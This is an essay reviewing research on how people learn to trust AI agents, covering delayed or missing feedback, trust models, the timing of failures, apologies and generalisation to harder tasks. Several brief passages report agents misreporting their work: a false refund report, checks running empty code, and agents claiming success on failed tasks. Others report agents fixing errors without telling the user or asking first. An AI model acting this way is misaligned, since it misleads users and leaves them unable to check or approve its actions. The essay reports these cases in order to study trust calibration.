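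People can learn how reliable an agent is from a few cases if the differences in reliability are large enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for each time. On the first four discussed, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students could change their answer and then saw the correct one.

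On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students to switch if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 61% is less surprising given that the students were very unsure of their answers to this question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

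Four rounds of feedback were enough for the students to treat a perfect assistant differently from a useless one. The evidence is weaker that they distinguished the perfect assistant from the one that was right half the time. The perfect assistant shifted their confidence significantly more, but the difference in how many students switched answers could be due to chance. Users of agents usually need to detect much smaller differences. An agent that gets 98% of tasks right has a 92% chance of making no mistakes in four tasks, and one that gets 90% right has a 66% chance.

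The students also had an easier job because each piece of feedback was about a single answer, not a job of many steps.

### When feedback is late

Delay can make learning harder even in simple tasks. In one experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learned to sort items into categories with either immediate or deferred feedback. Those with immediate feedback sorted 82% of the items correctly, compared with 74% for those with deferred feedback. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who failed to reach a minimum standard of learning, 17 from the deferred group and 3 from the immediate group.

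Delays also cause trouble when people must make new decisions before they see the results of earlier ones. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* describes an experiment in which people managed a simulated system for distributing stock, and their results were systematically worse than the best possible. The paper attributes this to "misperceptions of feedback". For example, a manager who is short of stock might order more, see no change because the goods are still on their way, and order again. Many studies of similar games report that players do worse with delays. But the game in this experiment also had several decision makers and other complications, so delay may not explain all of the poor performance.

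A user who keeps giving an agent new tasks is in a similar position. Suppose a firm has an agent file 10 refund claims a month, and 3 of them fail each month. The firm learns of a failure two months later, when no money has arrived. By the end of the third month it has filed 30 claims and 9 have failed, but it knows only about the 3 from the first month. The failure rate therefore looks like 3 out of 30, or 10%, when it is 30%.

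This happens because the firm counts recent claims as successes before any failures have had time to show up. Counting only claims at least two months old would give the right figure, 3 failures out of 10.

The backup in Wu's system failed unnoticed for 60 days. An owner who took silence as a good sign would have had more reason to trust it each week.

### When feedback is missing

People often see the results of only some of their decisions. An employer sees how the candidates they hired turn out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. Similarly, someone who uses an agent learns mostly about the results they happened to check.

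In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that people performed no worse after learning from such selective and biased feedback, though psychologists had worried it would mislead them. The participants had reconstructed their experience using what they knew about the task in general, rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. A follow-up with three experiments, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), supports the more specific account that people who don't see an outcome remember the case as if the most likely outcome had happened.

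Filling gaps this way can be sensible. An employer who assumes that the rejected candidates would mostly have done badly may be closer to the truth than one who forgets about them. But when an agent is usually right, filling gaps this way could hide its errors. Suppose a user checks a random 20 of an agent's 100 results and finds 2 errors. The error rate is probably around 10%, so about 8 of the other 80 results are wrong too. But each of those 80 is more likely to be right than wrong, so the user might remember them all as right. The user would then remember 2 errors in 100 tasks, and the error rate would seem to be 2%.

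This mistake wouldn't matter much for deciding whether to use the agent, because the agent is usually right at either rate. It would matter more for deciding how much to check the agent's work. If an error costs $500 and a check catches 60% of errors, a check is worth $30 per task at a 10% error rate, but only $6 at 2%. The memory experiments didn't involve AI agents, so it's only a guess that users make this mistake.

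Jones and colleagues repeated their AI assistant experiment without feedback. The 128 new students never saw the correct answers.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students it won over on the fifth, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how much people trusted it. Trust started high, and only evidence of errors lowered it. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as they saw it perform well.

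The students could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Across both experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. They had been confident about that question, so they may have known enough to spot some of the false arguments. But without feedback, spotting them didn't make the students more sceptical of the assistant later. Afterwards, they rated the assistant that was always wrong as no more error-prone than the one that was wrong half the time.

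The two groups took part at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. This time the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right until then persuaded 67% of the students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

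The 67% shows that good feedback can be dangerous. After four rounds of perfect advice, these students had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, and most of them then gave up a correct answer when its advice was false in the fifth. This kind of mismatch between the rounds people learn from and the round they face next makes an environment wicked.

These experiments studied advice, and they did not test delayed feedback because the students got feedback either immediately or never. The assistant was also trying to persuade the students of answers it had been told to defend, so it may have argued for false answers more convincingly than an agent that makes an honest mistake. But the students could compare the assistant's answer with their own, while a person who hands over a whole task may have no answer of their own to compare.

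### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who get little feedback on an AI model's performance often judge its overall reliability by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin found this in 2021, according to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024).

How well this works depends on how often the person is right. On questions with two possible answers, two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, then:

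chance of agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

| How often the person is right | Agreement with a model that is right 95% of the time | With a model that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 60% | 59% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An expert could tell these two models apart fairly quickly by counting how often they agree with each one. Someone who is right 60% of the time would need far more cases and might think both models are mediocre, and someone who is only guessing would learn nothing. So the people who most need help with a task are the least able to judge that help by whether they agree with it.

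Agreement is even less useful when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. A traveller who wrongly assumes that "refundable" means money back won't notice when an agent makes the same mistake.

Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Whatever its accuracy, each assistant agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. The student had answered exactly half of these questions correctly. The researchers think this may be why their students learned so little without feedback, while people in some earlier studies of human advisers did learn something. In ordinary use, people who know a subject well might do better than these students.

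### More trust but little more accuracy

Even prompt feedback on every case may not help people use an AI model much better. Ahn and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would go on a second date. They then saw an AI model's estimate and could revise their own. The model was right about 79% of the time on couples it hadn't seen in training.

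Some participants found out after each revised estimate whether the couple had gone on the date. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the model's estimates, either in general or for that couple. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The weight is above 1 if the person moves past the model's estimate. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, a person first estimates 25%, sees the model's 50%, and changes their answer to 75%, for a weight of 2.

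Feedback raised participants' trust, measured by weight of advice, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved their accuracy less, reducing errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the improvement could be due to chance. The charts had no reliable effect on trust and no detectable effect on accuracy.

This is partly because feedback made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the model's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved in the opposite direction rose from 3% to 7%. Very large movements either way made the estimates worse.

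People may have overshot because each couple either went on a second date or didn't. Suppose the model correctly estimates the chance at 70%. A participant who answers 100% will be closer to the outcome than the model in 7 cases out of 10, so overshooting usually seems better. In the other 3 cases, the participant is completely wrong. The experiment's payment formula penalised the square of the error, so the average penalty is 0.30 for always answering 100% and 0.21 for following the model. Participants saw only 12 couples, including two for practice, which is too few to learn reliably from the results that following the model is better.

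## Does it matter when a failure comes to light?

Suppose an AI agent rebooks ten flights for a traveller without trouble, but the traveller then learns that it never filed one of the refund claims. The traveller will presumably trust the agent less. How much less, and for how long, may depend on whether the failure happened on the first booking or the tenth, and on whether the traveller found out that day or two months later. Psychologists and engineers have studied the timing of failures for decades, but mostly with failures that people saw at once.

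### Trust falls faster than it rises

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a classic 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training, and rated their trust after each trial. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault. In Lee and Moray's statistical model of the ratings, trust on each trial depended partly on trust on the previous trial, so a loss carried over into later trials.

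Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still have a larger effect when they are common. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then asked which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. For each pair, participants made a first choice, got a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

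| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. A sensible person's trust would also fall faster than it rose, because a failure is more surprising than a success when the aid is usually right. If an aid has been right in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%, one more success raises its record to 81%, while one more failure lowers it to 76%, a change four times as large.

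The differences between the rows with bad advice are harder to defend. Participants lost 5.0 points of trust when bad advice led them to abandon a right answer, but 3.7 when they ignored the bad advice and got the answer right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Alternatively, participants may have followed the advice on trials where they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose.

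Good advice also raised participants' trust in the aid more when their first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Users may therefore give an agent less credit for a task they could have done alone.

A machine that acts may lose more trust than one that only advises. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had 324 people try a simulated smart home. They studied conflicts, in which the home works against something the user has just done, for example by turning off a light the user turned on. When conflicts occurred, higher levels of automation reduced trust more than lower ones. At the highest level the home acted automatically, and at a lower level it offered a list of suggestions that the user could change.

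### A simple model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn these patterns into a formula:

trust = a / (a + b)

*a* is the evidence in the machine's favour and *b* is the evidence against it. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1 whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

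For example, if a traveller starts with *a* and *b* both at 2, trust is 50%. A success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*. After ten successes *a* is 12, and trust is 12/14, or 86%. One failure then raises *b* to 5 and cuts trust to 12/17, or 71%. To get back to 86%, *a* has to reach 30, which takes 18 more successes.

When the record is longer, a failure lowers trust less, but trust takes longer to recover fully. After 100 successes, trust is 98%, and a failure lowers it only to 95%. But the traveller would then have to see 153 more successes before trust returned to its old level.

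If the machine's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles. With *r* for the machine's success rate, *s* for the weight of a success and *f* for the weight of a failure, it settles at:

r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 75%. These weights are invented and probably count failures too heavily. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, failures that weighed 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes would produce those averages. People may therefore have given failures extra weight, but a rating of 57 on a scale that ends in "I trust it completely" doesn't necessarily mean they expected the aid to be right 57% of the time.

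Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones searching for threats over 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's ratings, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 and 14 for two earlier models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict, and four people reported almost no trust throughout, however well the drones did.

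### Early and late failures

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. With the same invented weights, nine successes and one failure raise a traveller's trust from 50% to 69%, whenever the failure occurs.

The order does affect how far trust drops after the failure. If the failure comes first, trust drops 21 points, from 50% to 29%, and then climbs. If it comes last, trust climbs to 85% and then drops 16 points. So a researcher who measured trust right after the failure would find that early failures do more damage, while one who measured it at the end would find no difference.

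Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether early or late errors are worse. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which a large early error reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than a late one did, though the effect depended on how people used the algorithm in their decisions. In Ortner (2024), people playing rock-paper-scissors underused an algorithm's advice, especially after early errors, but came to rely on it more later. In Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice, and their trust fell significantly after both early and late errors. Some experiments with robots found the biggest loss of trust after a failure at the end of a task, while others found it after a severe error at the start.

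The Beta model needs an addition to explain lasting effects of order. This could be forgetting, which makes late failures lower final trust more because they have had less time to fade. If *a* and *b* both shrink by 10% before each new result, the traveller's trust ends at 79% after a failure on the first of ten tasks and at 63% after a failure on the last.

Early failures do more harm when people can stop using the agent. A traveller whose trust drops to 29% after a failed first booking may go back to rebooking flights by hand and never see the nine successes that would have followed. An experiment that makes everyone finish all the trials can't measure this effect, so laboratory studies may understate how much an early failure harms an agent's reputation.

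The disagreement may also come from measuring different things. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people drive a real robot through a slalom course, where they could let the robot steer or share control with it. The robot became less reliable at different points on the course. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data to study people's reactions to the spoken warning that followed each wrong turn. People responded most slowly when the robot became unreliable near the start, which the researchers interpret as slowness to recognise the problem. But only 39 of the 400 switches between the two modes followed a warning, so the evidence is thin.

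People who waited through more warnings before changing modes reported lower trust in the robot, yet they let it drive itself for more of the course. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that these people couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier way to drive. Whatever the reason, measuring reliance could lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring trust.

### When the discovery comes later

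Guo and Yang assume in their model that people learn each result as soon as a task ends, and they leave delayed results to future work. But their paper includes an example of a delay. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical check-up, and the person finds out at the doctor's office that the appointment had moved. The robot erred when it failed to update the calendar, but the person's trust didn't fall until the visit.

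While an agent's failure goes unnoticed, the person may keep giving it work, because their trust can fall only once they find out. The date of the failure also matters, because it affects how much the failure reveals about the agent today. If the developer has since replaced the agent's underlying model, an old error is weaker evidence than a new one.

A late discovery can also discredit results that the person had already accepted. The traveller had counted ten bookings as successes, which put trust at 86%. If the third booking turns out to have failed, the traveller must remove one success and add a failure. With the same weights as before, *a* becomes 11 and *b* becomes 5, so trust falls to 69%. That is close to the 71% that would have followed an ordinary failure on an eleventh task.

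But the traveller may also realise that a glance at the airline's app could never have revealed a missing refund. In that case, none of the ten bookings was evidence that the agent files claims properly. The traveller should return their trust in the agent on refunds to its starting value, then lower it to 2/7, or 29%, to account for the one known failure.

The traveller can recover much of this lost trust by asking the airline about the other nine claims. If all nine are in order, they count as real successes, and trust returns to 69%. If three more are missing, trust rises only to 36%. The sharp fall was therefore reasonable, but it would be a mistake to stay at 29% when a phone call could check the other claims.

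Checks can lose their value in the same way. When Wu found that some of the personal assistant's checks had been running empty code, every earlier pass from those checks became worthless, even though nothing new had gone wrong that day.

### When a sharp loss of trust is justified

How much one failure should matter depends on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose 90% of agents are good and fail 1% of the time, while the other 10% are poor and fail 30% of the time. A traveller who picks an agent at random and sees it fail on the first task should raise their estimate of the chance that it is poor from 10% to 77%. If it fails only after ten successes, the estimate should rise from under 1% to about 9%. A perfectly rational person can therefore lose much more trust after an early failure than after a late one.

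A false report is also worse than an honest failure. If the agent had told the traveller that it couldn't file the claim, the traveller would have learned only that it sometimes can't file claims. By reporting a claim that doesn't exist, it also gave the traveller a reason to doubt its other messages, including those about tasks it does well.

Some failures are little or no reason to trust an agent less. The last seat may sell while the agent is loading the page, or the traveller's instructions may have been ambiguous. An error in a restaurant booking is probably weak evidence of how well the agent handles refund claims.

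People can also misjudge a failure by not considering what they would use instead. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments on what they called *algorithm aversion*. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than they did.

People who learned that the algorithm was imperfect may have been right to trust it less, but they were wrong to switch to something worse. For example, a person might get 8% of refund claims wrong and use an agent that they believe gets 5% wrong. After a failure, they might reasonably raise their estimate for the agent to 6%. If each error costs $500, going back to handling claims by hand would still cost them an extra $10 per claim on average, plus their time.

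In a newer study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. This is a sensible response, but the participants could see what was wrong with a diagram by looking at it, which is easier than finding a missing refund.

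### Apologies, corrections and later successes

*Trust repair* means trying to win back trust after a failure, for example by apologising or explaining what went wrong. Most of the experiments on it used robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot did construction-style tasks, either delivering something or providing information. The researchers measured people's trust at the start, after a success, after a planned failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. Trust rose more after the success, fell less after the failure and recovered better after the apology on delivery tasks than on information tasks.

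It isn't clear how much of that recovery came from the apology, because each participant went through the same stages and trust might have recovered anyway. Participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it longer. Optimistic participants were mostly unbothered by a single error and didn't care about the apology. Pessimistic ones cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake. Participants became less willing to give the robot another task after repeated errors, sometimes after only two.

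The timing of an apology seems to matter too. In earlier experiments, a robot led people the wrong way and apologised either at once or when it next asked them to follow it, during a simulated emergency. The later apology worked better, and *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) also found that a delayed attempt at repair worked better than an early one. An apology may work better if the person still remembers it when they have a decision to make. *I dont believe you* (Sebo, 2019) adds that designers should consider how a failure is framed as well as how the robot responds to it.

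In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), later successes restored a robot's perceived reliability after a failure, even though the robot didn't apologise or explain itself. Participants watched videos of the robot picking up objects and putting them somewhere. Depending on the video, the robot fumbled an object, froze, chose the wrong object or place, or succeeded. Everyone then saw the robot succeed twice, and after each video they bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss.

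A success is a better basis for trust than an apology because it is evidence about how reliable the robot is. An apology is evidence only if it comes with something that makes the next failure less likely, such as a correction that the person can check. Otherwise a developer could train an agent to apologise persuasively, and its users' trust would recover while its error rate stayed the same.

Language-model agents can often correct an error themselves, but they don't always involve the user. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents recover from errors in tasks like those of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Without help, one model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely 20 times, but it told the user about the error and asked before fixing it in only 9 of those cases. When the researchers told it where the error was, it recovered completely 32 times but told the user and asked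 first in only 2. When it had a plan to follow, it told the user and asked first in 43 of 44 complete recoveries.

*SecondChance* measures what agents do after an error, but not how users' trust changes. Users would probably welcome many of the agents' corrections, but fixing a booking can mean cancelling it and paying for another, and the user may want to make that decision. If the agent reports the error first, the user can also check earlier work for the same mistake before approving the fix.

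## Do successes on easy tasks justify trust on harder and costlier ones?

After ten good flight rebookings, a traveller may give the agent a new kind of job, such as planning a month abroad or applying for a visa. The agent has no record on these tasks, so the traveller has to generalise from the rebookings. People often generalise about each other this way. Someone who teaches calculus can surely add, and a plumber who fixed the sink can probably fix the shower.

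Such guesses work fairly well because human skills tend to build on one another, but AI models may acquire their abilities in a different order. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that people generalise from a few examples using common sense and ideas about causes, while statistical AI systems mostly learn correlations from large amounts of data.

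### Guessing what else a model can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an early, large study of how people generalise about language models. It defines the *human generalization function* as a person's belief about whether a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another.

Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 judgments.

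People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour barely changed what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer did change it, which seems sensible.

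Models don't always fail where people expect. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, solved an economics problem about saving but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a soccer match but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. After trying the first model, a user gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user concludes that the second model can do any mathematics, gives it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, and gets wrong answers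 to a third of them.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared what eight models got right with what people would have expected. For a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right seems better than 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, and the much weaker Alpaca matched them worst, at 0.466. For a user who insists on 99%, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

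The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and could be due to chance. BERT also supplied the human beliefs in this test, and each belief followed a single answer. But at the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and scores this low mean that people would have given either model a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but people were no better at predicting them.

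All eight models are old, and they answered exam-style questions rather than carrying out tasks. Newer models may have fewer odd gaps in their abilities, but users get no more warning than before of the gaps they haven't found.

### How trust carries over between tasks

Research on robots suggests that people extend trust less readily from easy tasks to hard ones than from hard tasks to easy ones. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove in traffic. In each setting, participants saw either two successes or two failures on similar tasks. Before and after watching, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do other tasks.

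Trust carried over mostly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the task people had watched by only 0.28 points if the tasks were of the same type, and by 1.78 points if they were not. After a success, trust also carried over much more from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Among people who had watched the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed by 1.25 points from trust in the task they had seen, and trust in a harder one by 2.43.

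If this holds for AI agents, users already give less weight to successes on easy tasks when they move to harder ones. But these participants saw only two demonstrations each, and they could easily tell that parking between cars is harder than parking in an empty lot. It is less obvious which office tasks are hard for a language model.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a newer and larger experiment, found that trust also carries over between tasks that have little in common. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. They did ten rounds of each task in random order. In each round they could answer themselves or let the system answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the system's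 chance of being right next time.

For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. So a person who finished the picture task thinking the system was right 90% of the time would start the travel task about 12 points more optimistic than someone who finished the grammar task at 50%. People would also be slow to correct a wrong starting estimate, because they adjusted only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

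Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a mistake, since a rational person would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict outside the laboratory, because models that are good at one thing are often good at others. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Someone who chose Astra for programming because of its mathematics score would get a model that is very good at programming, but not the best one available.

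### Longer tasks fail more often

The data behind METR's time horizons show how fast agents' success on software tasks falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for the task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. For an 80% success rate, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a little over 3 hours, though this is a second-hand report. Two points are enough to fix a curve of this type:

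chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/16)^0.83]

Here *t* is the time in hours that a skilled person would need. The curve gives these values:

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

A user who tries such an agent on 20 half-hour tasks will probably see one failure or none. If they then give it two days' work, its chance of success is about 50%.

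The values between the two measured points are more reliable than those for very short tasks, but the 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. On this calculation, a longer horizon for Mythos wouldn't make short tasks any safer. If the 50% point were 30 hours and the 80% point stayed at 3, the curve would be flatter, and the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

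Newer models can do longer tasks. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), relaying another outlet's report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Agents therefore start to fail often at longer tasks than before, but a user who keeps giving them longer tasks will still reach that point.

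A task can be hard for reasons other than length. For the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's success on a week-long programming task is therefore weak evidence that it can do even a short task that depends on judgment.

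An agent can be a better choice than a human for a small job but not for a bigger one of the same kind. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. METR then estimated the budget at which a human would achieve as much as each agent for the same money. The agent was the better buy only below that budget, which was about $3,300 for the best agent and zero for the weakest.

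### A costly task isn't always a hard one

A task's difficulty is how likely the agent is to fail at it, and its stakes are how much harm a failure would do. The two often go together, but not always. Deleting a folder is easy but can be disastrous, while getting a hard chess puzzle wrong does no harm.

METR's time horizons measure task difficulty, but Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own warning that very few of its tasks are "punishing". An agent can break something, try again and still pass, whereas with a real bank account it may get only one try.

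Even if an agent fails equally often on all tasks, a record that justifies trusting it where failures cost little may not justify trusting it where they cost more. Suppose handing over a task saves $10 of the user's time. If a failure costs $50, the agent is worth using as long as it fails less than 20% of the time, and 14 tasks without a failure are enough to show that with 95% confidence. If a failure costs $20,000, the agent has to fail less than once in 2,000 tasks to be worth using, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 6,000 tasks without a failure.

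Low-stakes work may also give an agent no chance to make a serious mistake. An agent that has drafted 500 emails for a person to send has never been able to send one to the wrong client, so its clean record doesn't show whether it would.

The record on low-stakes tasks is probably also less accurate, because users have less reason to check them. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its low-stakes tasks wrong and the user notices one error in five. After 100 tasks, the user has seen 2 errors and believes the agent is wrong 2% of the time. If they then give it tasks where an error costs $2,000, they expect to lose $40 per task but lose $200. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents that failed were more likely to report success on easy tasks than on hard ones, which would hide even more of these errors.

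When a user relaxes too much, a better agent can produce worse results. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show this with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. In the model, a more capable AI system always helps a worker who judges it correctly, but a worker who overrates it may withdraw so much effort that total performance falls. For example, suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its user checks everything, correcting three-quarters of the errors, so that 95% of the final results are right. If the user then switches to an agent that is right 90% of the time and stops checking, only 90% of the results are right. Qi and Wang didn't test their model on people, so they can't say how often this happens.

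### Do people already adjust their trust to the task?

One reply is that people don't give an agent a single level of trust, so an easy record won't mislead them about a costly task. The best support for this comes from the 20 students who used OpenClaw. Besides the email and the internship offers, they had the agent find a payment deadline, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment was ready to hand in. They rated each task on five-point scales:

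| Task, in the order done | Trust | Wish to approve first | Need to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The students trusted the agent least with email, and they also wanted to approve its actions far more on that task than on any other. Their trust recovered on the next task, so the email task doesn't seem to have lowered their trust in the agent in general.

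The stakes alone can't explain the reaction to the email. Pochampally and colleagues designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. But the students wanted an approval step for it less than for any other task. The agent only named the file, and the student could look at it before submitting. Another person would see the email, and nobody could undo sending it. The researchers think this explains the difference, but caution that the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

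So the students protected themselves against one kind of risk, an irreversible act they knew about. There is less evidence that they adjusted their checking to the stakes. How much they rated needing to check the result didn't differ significantly between tasks, and it was no higher for the graded assignment than for the payment deadline. In written comments on the assignment, though, students said they would double-check the file themselves. With 20 people, the ratings could easily miss a real difference.

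The study also can't show that the students' trust was *calibrated*, although the paper uses that word, because the researchers measured only how successful the students thought the agent was. All the students came from one university and did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without showing them to the students first, and an agent that showed a draft might have lost much less trust.

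The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Biswas and colleagues, who found that beliefs carry over. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may form one general impression of an agent's competence and still decide task by task how much freedom to give it. If so, a user would insist on seeing an email before it goes out, but might read it less carefully because the agent had done well at finding files.

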